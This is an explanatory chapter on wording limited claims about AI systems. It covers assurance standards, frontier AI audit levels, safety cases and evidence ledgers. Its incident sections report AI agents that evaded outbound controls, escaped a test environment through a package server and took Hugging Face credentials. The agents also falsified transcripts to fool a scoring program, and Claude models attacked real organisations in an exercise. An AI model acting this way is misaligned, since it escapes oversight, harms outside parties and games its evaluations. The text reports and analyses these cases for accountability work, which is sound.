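Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signals as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. The signals are easier to connect in hindsight. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board, although other staff had seen it in use. That may excuse the leaders, but a claim made in a company's name should be consistent with the company's records, including records the person making the claim hasn't read.

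OpenAI added on 28 July that the environment had not given the models "direct" internet access. This is true, and a configuration file can support it. But an outside organisation that the test could affect, such as Hugging Face, needs to know whether the models could get out by any route. A configuration file can't show that, just as the list of tools in the email case couldn't show what the agent sent. Even a test of the firewall might have misled, because a tester who checked only the direct route would have recorded a pass. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got out through the package server.

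Records from two companies eventually established what had happened. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an intruder had taken them, and its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package server. The companies kept their records separately, so the match between them is much stronger evidence than either company's account alone.

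### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), is a good example of a bounded report because readers can find out what each main finding depends on.

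The agreement covered the period from 26 June to 13 July and seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. It excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies. METR says that nearly all the transcripts it reviewed date from 7 July or later. Fortune (2026) gives the scope as 7 to 13 July, which matches the dates of nearly all those transcripts but not the period in the agreement.

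METR also discloses the terms of its access. It could request data but not retrieve any from OpenAI's systems itself, and it could not run the internal research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the published text. METR says that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It also admits that its concern about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

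On the first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in, so they couldn't show what share of agents took part. OpenAI then supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, and METR revised its report. METR now estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

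To find out how complete the transcripts were, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. It concludes that it had "a bit over 90%" of the agents' activity on the board. This is Brömme's coverage ratio, with the board as the list of expected events. The sample is small, so if METR had traced 91 of the 100 messages, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 84 to 96 per cent. The list is also incomplete, because agents exchanged messages elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the main board holds at least 95 per cent of what the agents sent through the package server. METR says this is consistent with its own understanding but that it did not check carefully.

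METR found falsified commands or outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent. Agents believed that the program scoring their work would read the transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious trials. METR says it cannot rule out subtler ones, because they would be harder to detect.

METR had agents do most of the reading because people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and METR did not notice for some time. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but isn't confident that it would have caught a lie.

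The report also corrects an earlier claim about motive. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. METR found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Many agents had concluded their task was impossible, so they had no use for a solution and wanted to learn how to fool the scoring program instead. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as METR's, still describes an attempt to steal solutions. METR had not seen that report before publication, and the agreement did not cover checking it.

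The evidence in July would have supported the narrower claim that the agents searched Hugging Face for material that might help them pass the test. Both accounts of the motive are consistent with that claim. METR's account seems better supported, since METR traced the agents' messages and written reasoning over several days. But that reasoning is still the agents' own account of themselves, so the hedge "seemed" is appropriate.

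METR did not investigate one OpenAI researcher's suggestion that agents joined in because training had taught them to collaborate. It doesn't know why many agents stopped at once early on 12 July. It also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including whether a developer's remedies address the causes, could take weeks or months. OpenAI can therefore cite METR's report as evidence of how the agents behaved, but not as evidence that its remedies will work.

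### Anthropic's instruction that there was no internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during hacking exercises. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the environments.

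A prompt shows what its author believes about the environment. Neither company knew of the mistake, and the claim of "no internet access" seems to have rested only on what each thought the other had arranged. The evidence would have supported "we have told the model that it has no internet access, and nobody has confirmed this". Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or reviewing the network logs more thoroughly, could have exposed the problem. OpenAI's models had to find an unknown flaw to get out, but here, trying to open a public web page from one of the machines would probably have refuted the claim of no internet access.

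The models also relied on the prompt. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that what it was about to do would be a real attack if the internet were real. It had good evidence that the prompt was wrong, but it then explained that evidence away by concluding that everything was staged, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026.

The oldest of the three models continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic says this is consistent with newer models behaving better, but that it would need more tests to be confident. The three models also faced different exercises, which could account for the difference.

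Anthropic's report on its July search of 141,006 runs identified three incidents, in six runs, and stated that the earliest dated to April. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published in September, explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts from machines with internet access. Staff came across these transcripts while assembling material for METR and found a fourth incident in them, from January. "We identified three incidents" is still true of the July search, but "The earliest incidents date to April" was false when Anthropic published it. "The earliest incidents we have found date to April" would have been accurate.

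Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but finding four out of four incidents that Anthropic already knew about is weak evidence that the search misses little. By the zero-failure bound, the search could still miss up to 53 per cent of such incidents. The finding also doesn't cover milder incidents.

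METR (2026) wrote in a note about its own security that it had done "an initial scan" of its evaluations and "currently" had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident, which shows why both qualifications were worth including.

### A detector advertised as 98 per cent accurate

An advertiser can also overclaim by quoting a genuine test result for a use the test didn't cover. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. From November 2022 until about June 2024, its website claimed 98 per cent accuracy, or more exactly 98.3. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, challenged the claim in an August 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*.

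According to the complaint, Workado had neither built the model behind its detector nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had developed the model for an undergraduate thesis and published it with their test results. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado advertised it mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing, including text from AI systems that the students had not used in training. It also told customers that the detector was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia.

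| Text in the students' tests | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | Share of all texts classified correctly | 98.3%, the figure Workado advertised |
| Non-academic, by people and AI | Share of all texts classified correctly, best result | 74.5% |
| Non-academic, by AI only | Share detected as AI-written | 53.2% |

The published results that Workado relied on already contained the lower figures that undermined its claim. Those results would have supported a sentence such as "in its developers' tests, the underlying model classified 98.3 per cent of academic texts correctly, and at best 74.5 per cent of other texts".

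The FTC went slightly beyond its own evidence too. In its announcement of the proposed order, the FTC gave the detector's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content as 53 per cent. In the complaint, that number is the share of AI-written texts that the model detected, and accuracy also depends on how it treats texts by people. Suppose both non-academic figures come from one test with equal numbers of each kind, and let s be the share of human texts that the model classified correctly. Then

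(53.2 + s) / 2 = 74.5, so s = 95.8 per cent.

On those assumptions, the detector would miss nearly half of AI-written texts but wrongly flag only about 4 per cent of human writers. A teacher worried about false accusations would care more about the second figure. The complaint's comparison with a coin toss is fair for the use it describes, where a marketer submits only AI-written copy to see whether it will be caught.

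US advertising law requires a company to have a *reasonable basis* for a factual claim about its product before publishing the claim. The complaint therefore alleges that the 98 per cent claim was false or misleading, "or was not substantiated at the time the representation was made". The quoted wording covers claims that turn out to be true but that the company lacked evidence for when it made them. Without it, companies could publish a claim and look for evidence only if somebody complained.

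The FTC's final order allows Workado to make claims about how well its AI-detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and Workado has "competent and reliable evidence" for them when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence, so a later investigator can compare the claims with what the company knew. The order binds only Workado, and because it settled the case, the allegations are not court findings. What counts as competent and reliable evidence for an AI product is unsettled. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its client note *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), expects it to include information on how the developer trained and tested the model.

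### How these cases came to light

The three cases show that such overclaims occur, but not how often, because an environment that stays isolated produces no incident report and the FTC has no reason to pursue an accurate advertisement. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, cautions that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". OpenAI's announcement also prompted Anthropic's search, so the two disclosures are not independent. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in environments from one partner, so they may have resulted from a single mistake.

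Other cases may never have come to light. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into did not notice until Anthropic told them. A developer that keeps fewer transcripts, or never searches them, will have fewer incidents to disclose, so counting disclosures is a poor way to compare developers' safety. The FTC's choice of cases is also selective. Test results published online contradicted Workado's figure, and a company whose product nobody has tested is probably harder to catch.

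Anthropic's first search gives a rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But four of the six were attempts at the same exercise, and the search had missed some of the runs with internet access. The ratio also combines how often a test environment is connected by mistake with how often a model with a connection attacks a real system. To measure the first, someone would have to list the environments, test each one's connections, and publish the passes along with the failures.

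## How limited conclusions are worded and read

METR used the words "an initial scan" to tell readers how little work it had done to reach its finding. Accountants have fixed terms for the same purpose. Under ISAE 3000, the standard Zhao and colleagues used as a model for their auditable claims, a practitioner gives either *reasonable* or *limited* assurance.

Reasonable and limited assurance differ in *engagement risk*, the risk that the practitioner reaches an inappropriate conclusion about information that contains a material error. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must reduce this risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the risk may be higher, but the work must still be likely to raise users' confidence to a degree that the IAASB calls "clearly more than inconsequential". Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because practitioners test selectively and much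 of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

A practitioner who gives limited assurance may mainly question staff and compare figures, with little or no testing of controls. She may examine fewer items, or use quarterly data instead of monthly. If a figure looks odd, she may accept an explanation from staff that fits what she already knows.

According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Limited Assurance Engagements* (2020), a section of its audit manual, the significance of an error depends on what users need to know, not on the level of assurance. The size of error that matters therefore stays the same in limited assurance, but the practitioner accepts a greater chance of missing one. She must not ignore signs of trouble. If the criteria allow an error rate of 10 per cent and a test finds 9 per cent, she may have to do more work before she can conclude anything.

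### The same claim at both levels

Suppose the firm asks for assurance on its March claim, which covers forty emails. The table shows what the work and the conclusion might look like at each level.

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Match all forty emails with grants, obtain evidence that both logs are complete, and try to send files without going through the gateway | Interview the administrators, read the approval settings, and match five of the forty emails with grants |
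| Conclusion | "In our opinion, the firm's statement is correct in all material respects." | "Based on the work described above, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the firm's statement is materially wrong." |

The first conclusion has the *positive form*, an opinion on the claim itself. The second describes what the practitioner noticed. Someone who had hardly looked could write it truthfully, so its value depends on the work behind it. If one of the forty emails had no grant, a random sample of five would miss it 87.5 per cent of the time. If four had none, the sample would miss all four 57 per cent of the time.

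The IAASB requires a limited assurance report to summarise the work done and to state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. The summary matters because limited assurance ranges from barely meaningful to just below reasonable assurance. Two reports with the same concluding sentence can rest on very different amounts of work.

The phrase "in all material respects" is hard to apply to a claim about every email. Under Zhao and colleagues' rule, a single unapproved email contradicts the claim, but an accountant might judge one unapproved email in forty immaterial and still give a positive conclusion. The firm and the practitioner should decide before the work begins whether a single unapproved email rules out a positive conclusion, and the report should state their decision.

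The IAASB does not accept missing evidence as grounds for a firm's request to change from reasonable to limited assurance. The practitioner must instead qualify her conclusion, decline to give one (which resembles a verdict of "undecidable"), or withdraw where the law allows. A qualified conclusion uses the words "except for". If an hour is missing from a server's log, for example, it might begin "Except for the possible effects of the missing hour". This form suits a gap that affects only part of the claim, because the practitioner can still state what the remaining evidence supports.

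### One date or a whole period

Customers of technology companies often receive a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service provider's controls over security and related matters such as confidentiality. A *type 1* report covers the design of the controls on one date. A *type 2* report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The type is separate from the level of assurance, and a type 1 report is not a limited assurance report.

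A type 1 opinion on the firm's approval gate might be that, on 31 March, its design was suitable for stopping unapproved emails. That opinion could be correct even if somebody had switched the gate off for most of March. A type 2 opinion for January to June would require the auditor to test the gate's operation during those months, and would not cover July. It would still be weaker than the type 1 opinion in one respect, because a control can work effectively overall despite an isolated lapse.

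OpenAI's phrase "highly isolated" also described a design. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to companies that develop the most capable models. These companies already obtain SOC 2 reports and other security certifications, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covered company-wide governance or compliance with the company's safety framework.

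They suggest testing whether such a framework operates by looking for documented occasions when it stopped or materially changed a decision to develop or release a model. This is a much better test than reading the framework. A company with no such occasions may have a framework that nobody follows, or it may never have had a model that crossed a threshold. To tell which, the auditor has to know how often the rule applied, as with the firm's empty log for April.

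### Four levels for audits of AI companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs). The table paraphrases their example of a conclusion at each level.

| Level | Duration | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through a programming interface, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Three weeks of testing produced no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only skilled elicitation would reveal; any deliberate concealment |
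| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's internals, samples of logs, internal safety documents, and staff in several departments | We repeated the company's own capability tests, and it followed its release procedure for this deployment | Problems outside the samples; sustained concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | The company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
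| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also hardware checks, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits on modifying its models, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Methods of evasion that the designers of the checks did not foresee |

Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner can examine the same claim with either limited or reasonable assurance. The AALs change the claim as well as the confidence, since AAL-1 concerns one system and AAL-3 the whole company. Brundage and colleagues vary the claim to avoid what they call *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor is right about the part she examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, she might find that the main product has good controls but never see an internal model with wider permissions. The drawback is that a label such as "AAL-2" doesn't specify what the auditor concluded,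 or about which system.

The word "audit" could also mislead at AAL-1, the lowest level, where the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some standards in other fields would not count such work as an audit. The conclusions of an AAL-1 audit also go out of date quickly.

According to a January 2026 report, assessors had already carried out early pilots at AAL-1. The report projected that AAL-2 would become practical by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 no earlier than 2027, if investment began soon. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 took ten business days, about as long as an AAL-1 audit. METR's investigation at OpenAI is harder to assign a level, because its researchers obtained more than a thousand internal transcripts but spent only six days on site and studied one episode. Listing the access, duration and questions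 for each would inform a reader better than an AAL label.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Some of them work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for such work.

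### Naming the claims that a reader might infer

Readers cannot tell from a general disclaimer, such as "this report is subject to limitations", which conclusions to avoid. It is more useful to name the stronger claims readers are likely to infer and explain why the evidence does not support them.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a preprint, do this for a certificate about withdrawn permissions. An agent can leave behind queued messages, scheduled jobs and credentials that outlast the program that created them. The certificate states that a withdrawn permission can no longer cause any new action at a listed set of systems. A reader could easily take that to mean "the agent has stopped", so Zhu and Wang list four nearby claims that the certificate does not make:

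- Every process has stopped. Shared work may continue under a different permission.
- The task is finished. The certificate doesn't concern its goal.
- Earlier actions have been undone. An email that left before the cutoff has still left.
- All effects in the physical world have ceased. The certificate covers only the listed systems.

In a passage headed "Claim discipline", they limit the conclusions from their experiments in the same way. Their software gave the expected result in all 17 test cases, but no outside provider took part, and the system names in the cases stand only for kinds of system. They therefore attribute the results only to the system that produced them and make no claim about a real deployment. The same team wrote the cases, the software and the program that checked it, so these results have the same weakness as Abak's own tests of AIREP.

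The "Claim discipline" passage comes late in that preprint. A second preprint, *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), has a "Claim boundary" in its introduction. Its claims apply only to registered routes, and the method does not discover unregistered ones. Putting the limit in the introduction seems better because readers who stop there will still have seen it.

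### Replacing the phrase

AGILAB's policy on public claims lists phrases that its developers may not use, each with a replacement. "Tamper-proof" becomes "tamper-evident", which developers may use only if the software includes a program that recomputes the digests. "Certified" becomes "supported by local tests, release proof, or published artifacts". "Full audit trail" becomes a "bounded evidence trail" for the documented workflow. Developers must update the policy in the same change that adds the evidence for a new claim, and badges may not include features that are only planned.

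The replacements vary in quality. A narrower claim should still be one that could turn out to be false, and "tamper-evident" meets that standard because a reader can change an entry and check whether the program detects the change. The policy also replaces "EU AI Act compliant" with "designed toward auditability and reproducible engineering evidence". This avoids a false legal claim, but it describes an intention, which hardly any finding could contradict.

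The policy also defines an error code for a public claim that is broader than its evidence. A program that recomputes digests and looks for missing files can't judge alone whether a claim is too broad, so a person still has to compare the claim with the evidence.

The next table applies the same approach to common phrases about AI systems, using the firm's agent and the tests described earlier.

| Common phrase | Narrower wording | Evidence it needs |
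|---|---|---|
| "The log is tamper-proof." | "If somebody changes an entry, it will no longer match its digest." | A program that recomputes the digests, and original digests that the operator can't replace |
| "We keep a full audit trail." | "The agent's log has entries for 38 of the 40 emails that the gateway delivered for it in March." | The gateway's log |
| "A person reviews every email." | "For each email delivered in March, a signed-in person had approved the recipient and the file." | A matching grant for every delivery |
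| "Independently audited." | "An outside auditor assessed the design of the approval gate on 31 March and did not test its operation." | The auditor's report |
| "The model cannot carry out this attack." | "The model failed in all ten attempts with these tools, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 26 per cent." | Records of ten independent attempts |
| "The agent is safe." | "This version sent no file without approval in 300 tests on different prompts. The 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate in such tests is 1 per cent." | The test records and the version tested |

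### Whether readers see the difference

Careful wording achieves little if readers take both forms of conclusion to mean "checked". The sustainability nonprofit Ceres argues that limited assurance "may convey a false sense of comfort". *Managing Expectations*, a working paper by Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025), quotes this argument and reports an experiment on the question.

The participants were 117 MBA students, who stood in for private investors, and 110 experienced auditors. Each read a fictional electronics company's statement about its water use, with an assurance report at one of the two levels. They then rated on 11-point scales how confident they were that the statement was fair, accurate and complete.

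The students were less confident in the statement when it came with limited rather than reasonable assurance. But with limited assurance, they still trusted it more than the auditors did, even though the auditors had to imagine that their own firm had provided the assurance. With reasonable assurance, the two groups did not differ significantly.

The students had also read the report more carefully than most investors would, because Bhaskar and colleagues didn't let them continue until they had correctly identified its level of assurance. The experiment therefore tests whether people understand the wording once they are made to notice it, not how many would notice it unprompted. Readers who skim may well overrate limited assurance by more than the students did.

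The evidence that the gap is wider for limited assurance is modest. If the gap were the same at both levels, a difference at least this large in the predicted direction would appear about 4 per cent of the time, or about 8 per cent counting both directions. The benchmark is auditors' confidence, and auditors may also trust limited assurance too much or too little. KPMG, which sells assurance, supported the research with a grant.

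In other experiments on company reports, however, readers sometimes failed to distinguish limited from reasonable assurance, and in one experiment small changes in wording seem to have led investors to mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance. The students in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment also tended to find managers more credible when those managers had chosen reasonable assurance, though the result was weak. A client might similarly read "we commissioned an audit" as evidence of a company's good character, whatever the auditor concluded.

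### When a summary drops the limits

Many people will read only a summary of an assurance report, possibly one written by a language model. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models stated results more broadly than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Three of them, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. Newer models may do better or worse.

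A summary of an assurance report can overstate a finding just by changing the tense. If "the agent sent no unapproved emails in March" becomes "the agent does not send unapproved emails", a finding about the past has become a prediction. A second summary may shorten this to "the agent is safe".

People also drop qualifiers, including in work about assurance. Brundage and colleagues write in their executive summary that auditors at the highest level, AAL-4, "can rule out the possibility of materially significant deception by the auditee". In their detailed description of that level, they allow for new methods of evasion and concede that no verification system gives absolute guarantees. Bhaskar and colleagues write in their introduction that the gap between investors and auditors "dissipates entirely" with reasonable assurance. Their results show only that the gap was not significant, and the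 students' average confidence was still slightly higher than the auditors'.

A firm that publishes an assurance report can reduce the risk that summaries leave out the limits on its conclusions by writing its own summary and checking each sentence against the full conclusion. It could also have several language models summarise the report before publication, and rewrite any sentence whose limit the summaries regularly leave out.

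### An answer for the person who has to decide

A manager who must decide today whether the agent may email contracts could reasonably object to a report worded this way. She asked whether the agent was safe to use, and the report gave her dates, versions, gaps in the logs and a statement that no problems had come to the assessor's attention. If she can't use that to decide, she may ignore the report or read it as approval.

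Many reports deserve this complaint, but vaguer claims wouldn't help her. It is better to open with the decision and its conditions in one sentence: "Let the agent email contracts to outside counsel until 30 June, provided that every email passes through the gateway and the model does not change." The evidence can follow. Anyone who quotes only the opening sentence will then quote the conditions too, unless they deliberately cut them.

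A sentence stating a limited conclusion has room for only two or three conditions. These should be the ones that would change the decision if they failed, and the rest can go in the body of the report. A manager who relies on the conclusion must also be able to check each condition. She can find out whether the model has changed, but "provided that the agent behaves as expected" gives her nothing specific to check.

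Someone on the manager's side, such as a risk officer, may be better placed than the practitioner to write that sentence. ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to separate her conclusion clearly from any recommendations, and she may not know how much a mistaken email would harm the client. A risk officer can combine the practitioner's conclusion with that knowledge. Leaving the sentence to the risk officer also keeps the practitioner from becoming responsible for a decision she would later have to assess.

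A claim that the evidence can't settle can still lead to a clear decision. If the gateway's log doesn't show whether the agent or a colleague sent an email, the manager can refuse to widen the agent's access until the log records who sent each one.

Leading with the decision is a plausible remedy, but Bhaskar and colleagues did not test it, and they leave the question of how to make readers aware of the level of assurance to later research. It also can't add information that the work didn't produce. The IAASB notes that practitioners can't ordinarily quantify the level of assurance, so neither form of conclusion would tell a manager the probability of an unapproved email. She would need test results with a stated bound. The IAASB also accepts that limited assurance may not be meaningful where a mistake would have very serious consequences. In that case, she should ask for more work before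 deciding.

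## Safety cases and the combining of evidence

When the manager is deciding whether to let the agent email contracts, she may have a test of the mail gateway, a month of logs and a copy of the network settings. None of these is enough on its own for her to decide. A *safety case* is a structured argument that combines such evidence to support the claim that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies.

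### A small case for the email agent

In the *claims-arguments-evidence* notation, a top claim rests on sub-claims, an argument gives the reason those sub-claims are enough, and each branch ends in evidence. A *side-claim* is the assumption that justifies a step, like Toulmin's warrant. *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN) uses much the same tree, but with "goals" for claims, "strategies" for arguments and "solutions" for evidence. It also has separate boxes for context and assumptions.

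Suppose that after the March breach the firm set its gateway to refuse any file from the agent that has no matching grant. The top claim for June might be that at most 1 in 100 of the agent's attempts to send a file outside the firm without a grant will succeed. It has three sub-claims:

1. Every file the agent sends out must pass the gateway. The evidence is an access restriction: network settings that block other routes, and records of failed attempts to use them.
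2. The gateway refuses at least 99 per cent of files without a valid grant. The evidence is a test with 300 different emails whose grants were missing, expired or for another file, all of which it refused.
3. The gateway works in live use as it did in the test. The evidence is the May logs, which show the same software version and settings, and a grant for every delivery.

The side-claim is that the firm will suspend the case if anyone changes the agent's tools, the network or the gateway. The context is policy P-7, version 3. A top claim of "no unapproved file will leave" would overstate the evidence even with every link in place, because 300 refusals are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1 per cent.

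| Missing link | Strongest top claim left |
|---|---|
| Access restriction | At most 1 in 100 attempts *through the gateway* will succeed, and other routes may be open. |
| Tests | Files must pass the gateway, which delivered none without a grant in May. Nobody knows how often it would refuse one. |
| Logs | The gateway refused all 300 files in the test, and nobody has checked that the live gateway has the same settings. |
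| Side-claim about changes | The claim applied to the system as it stood on 31 May. |

Strong evidence in one branch of a safety case can't make up for a gap in another. If the firm sent 30,000 test emails instead of 300, it would still know nothing about an agent with a tool that creates public links.

### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, 2020) sets out a stricter way to build and challenge safety cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model lacks the ability to add unacceptable cyber risk.

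One claim in Barrett and colleagues' example is that the developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The premises are that monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within another five, and the model goes offline within one more. These add up to seven days only if no time passes between the steps, so Barrett and colleagues include that as a side-claim. With it, the conclusion follows from the premises. *Logical soundness*, as they use the term, also requires the evidence for each premise to pass a credibility threshold that the assessors set beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby leave the choice of threshold to the assessors.

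A *defeater* is a specific reason for doubt. If the evidence for a one-day shutdown is a successful drill, one defeater is that executives might not follow the procedure under real pressure. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types, all of which could arise for the email agent. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as an unapproved file in a journalist's inbox. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as proof that somebody edited the test records. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the possibility that the test emails came from a staff account, to which the gateway applies different rules.

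Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it affects and every claim above it are unsupported. The developer can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept a minor remainder as a *residual doubt* after assessing its risk. That last option is difficult for new kinds of attack. Developers propose monitoring because nobody can foresee such attacks, but for the same reason nobody can estimate well how many the monitoring would miss.

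Barrett and colleagues quantified doubts by asking 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, playing 40 kinds of expert, for probabilities over up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's users. It gave seven of the eight defeaters it assessed a probability between 62 and 73 per cent, and the estimates varied little when the team repeated the exercise. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but it is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes.

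Confidence in the parts of the tree is then combined to give confidence in the claim above them. The *product* method multiplies the confidence in each part, and the *sum of doubts* method subtracts all the doubts from 1, which is the bound used earlier for the stop order. The seven-day claim depends on seven judgements, three about evidence and four about side-claims. With illustrative values of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the evidence, and some doubt about the side-claims, the product is 0.2 and the sum of doubts gives 0. Reaching 95 per cent confidence in the claim would require about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of the seven judgements. An argument with 50 judgements would require 99.9 per cent in each.

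Both methods penalise thoroughness. Including the side-claim about delays lowers the figure, even though omitting it wouldn't make delays any less likely. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to correct for this by hand, which makes the result more subjective. They warn that the absolute figures mean little and recommend using them mainly to compare versions of an argument.

Barrett and colleagues write that both methods assume the claims are independent, but only multiplying does, as with the stop order. In the example, monitoring, revision and shutdown may share a team and a budget, so multiplying may understate the chance that all three succeed. Dependence is a bigger problem when two pieces of evidence support the *same* claim, because it makes their agreement seem like stronger evidence than it is.

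### Two clean tests and one checking program

For a claim C and two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, Barrett and colleagues give this relation:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The left side is the factor by which E₂ raises confidence in C. It is large if E₂ was unlikely given E₁ alone but would be likely if C were true.

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the gateway is sound. The firm tests it, then an outside tester does, and it passes both tests. But both testers use the firm's program to spot unapproved deliveries, and there is a 10 per cent chance that this program misses them all. If the program works, a faulty gateway has a 1 per cent chance of passing a test. A sound gateway always passes.

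A faulty gateway therefore passes one test with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.109. It passes both with probability 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1, or about 0.1001. By Bayes' rule,

P(sound | one clean test) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.109) = 90.2%,

P(sound | two clean tests) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1001) = 90.9%.

| Evidence | Confidence that the gateway is sound |
|---|---|
| One clean test | 90.2% |
| Two clean tests with the same checking program | 90.9% |
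| Two clean tests with separate programs that fail independently | 98.8% |
| One clean test with a program known to work | 99.0% |

After the first clean test, the second was 99 per cent likely to be clean too, so it could add almost no evidence. More tests with the same program could never raise the manager's confidence above 91 per cent. She would do better to plant an unapproved delivery and see whether the program finds it. If that settles whether the program works, the first test alone will be more informative than both tests were without this check.

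### A ledger for evidence about agents

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) proposes a *ledger* for combining the results of different checking methods. Each entry is an *obligation*, which names a deployment, a requirement, the situations where it applies, and the standard of evidence that would be enough. An *exact* standard covers every possible run under stated assumptions. A *suite* standard requires no violations in a named set of runs that exercised the requirement. A *risk* standard requires an upper bound on the probability of failure in stated conditions of use.

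An obligation is *established* if the evidence meets its standard. It is *addressed but not established* if a method in use could supply the right kind of claim but the evidence falls short. It is *unaddressed* if no method in use could supply that kind of claim.

Huang's preprint applies five methods to 456 recorded runs of a telecoms support agent, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the agent and another model as the customer.

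| Method | What it asks | Runs flagged | Running total | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Did the run reach the required outcome? | 231 | 231 | How the agent got there |
| Rule checker | Did the agent break any of 19 listed rules? | 338 | 391 | Unlisted rules, and the agent's reasons |
| Support check | Did the action rest on information that still stood? | 117 | 401 | Whether a well-founded action was allowed |
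| Early-warning monitor | Does the run so far resemble runs that failed? | 183 | 407 | Failures missing from its training labels |
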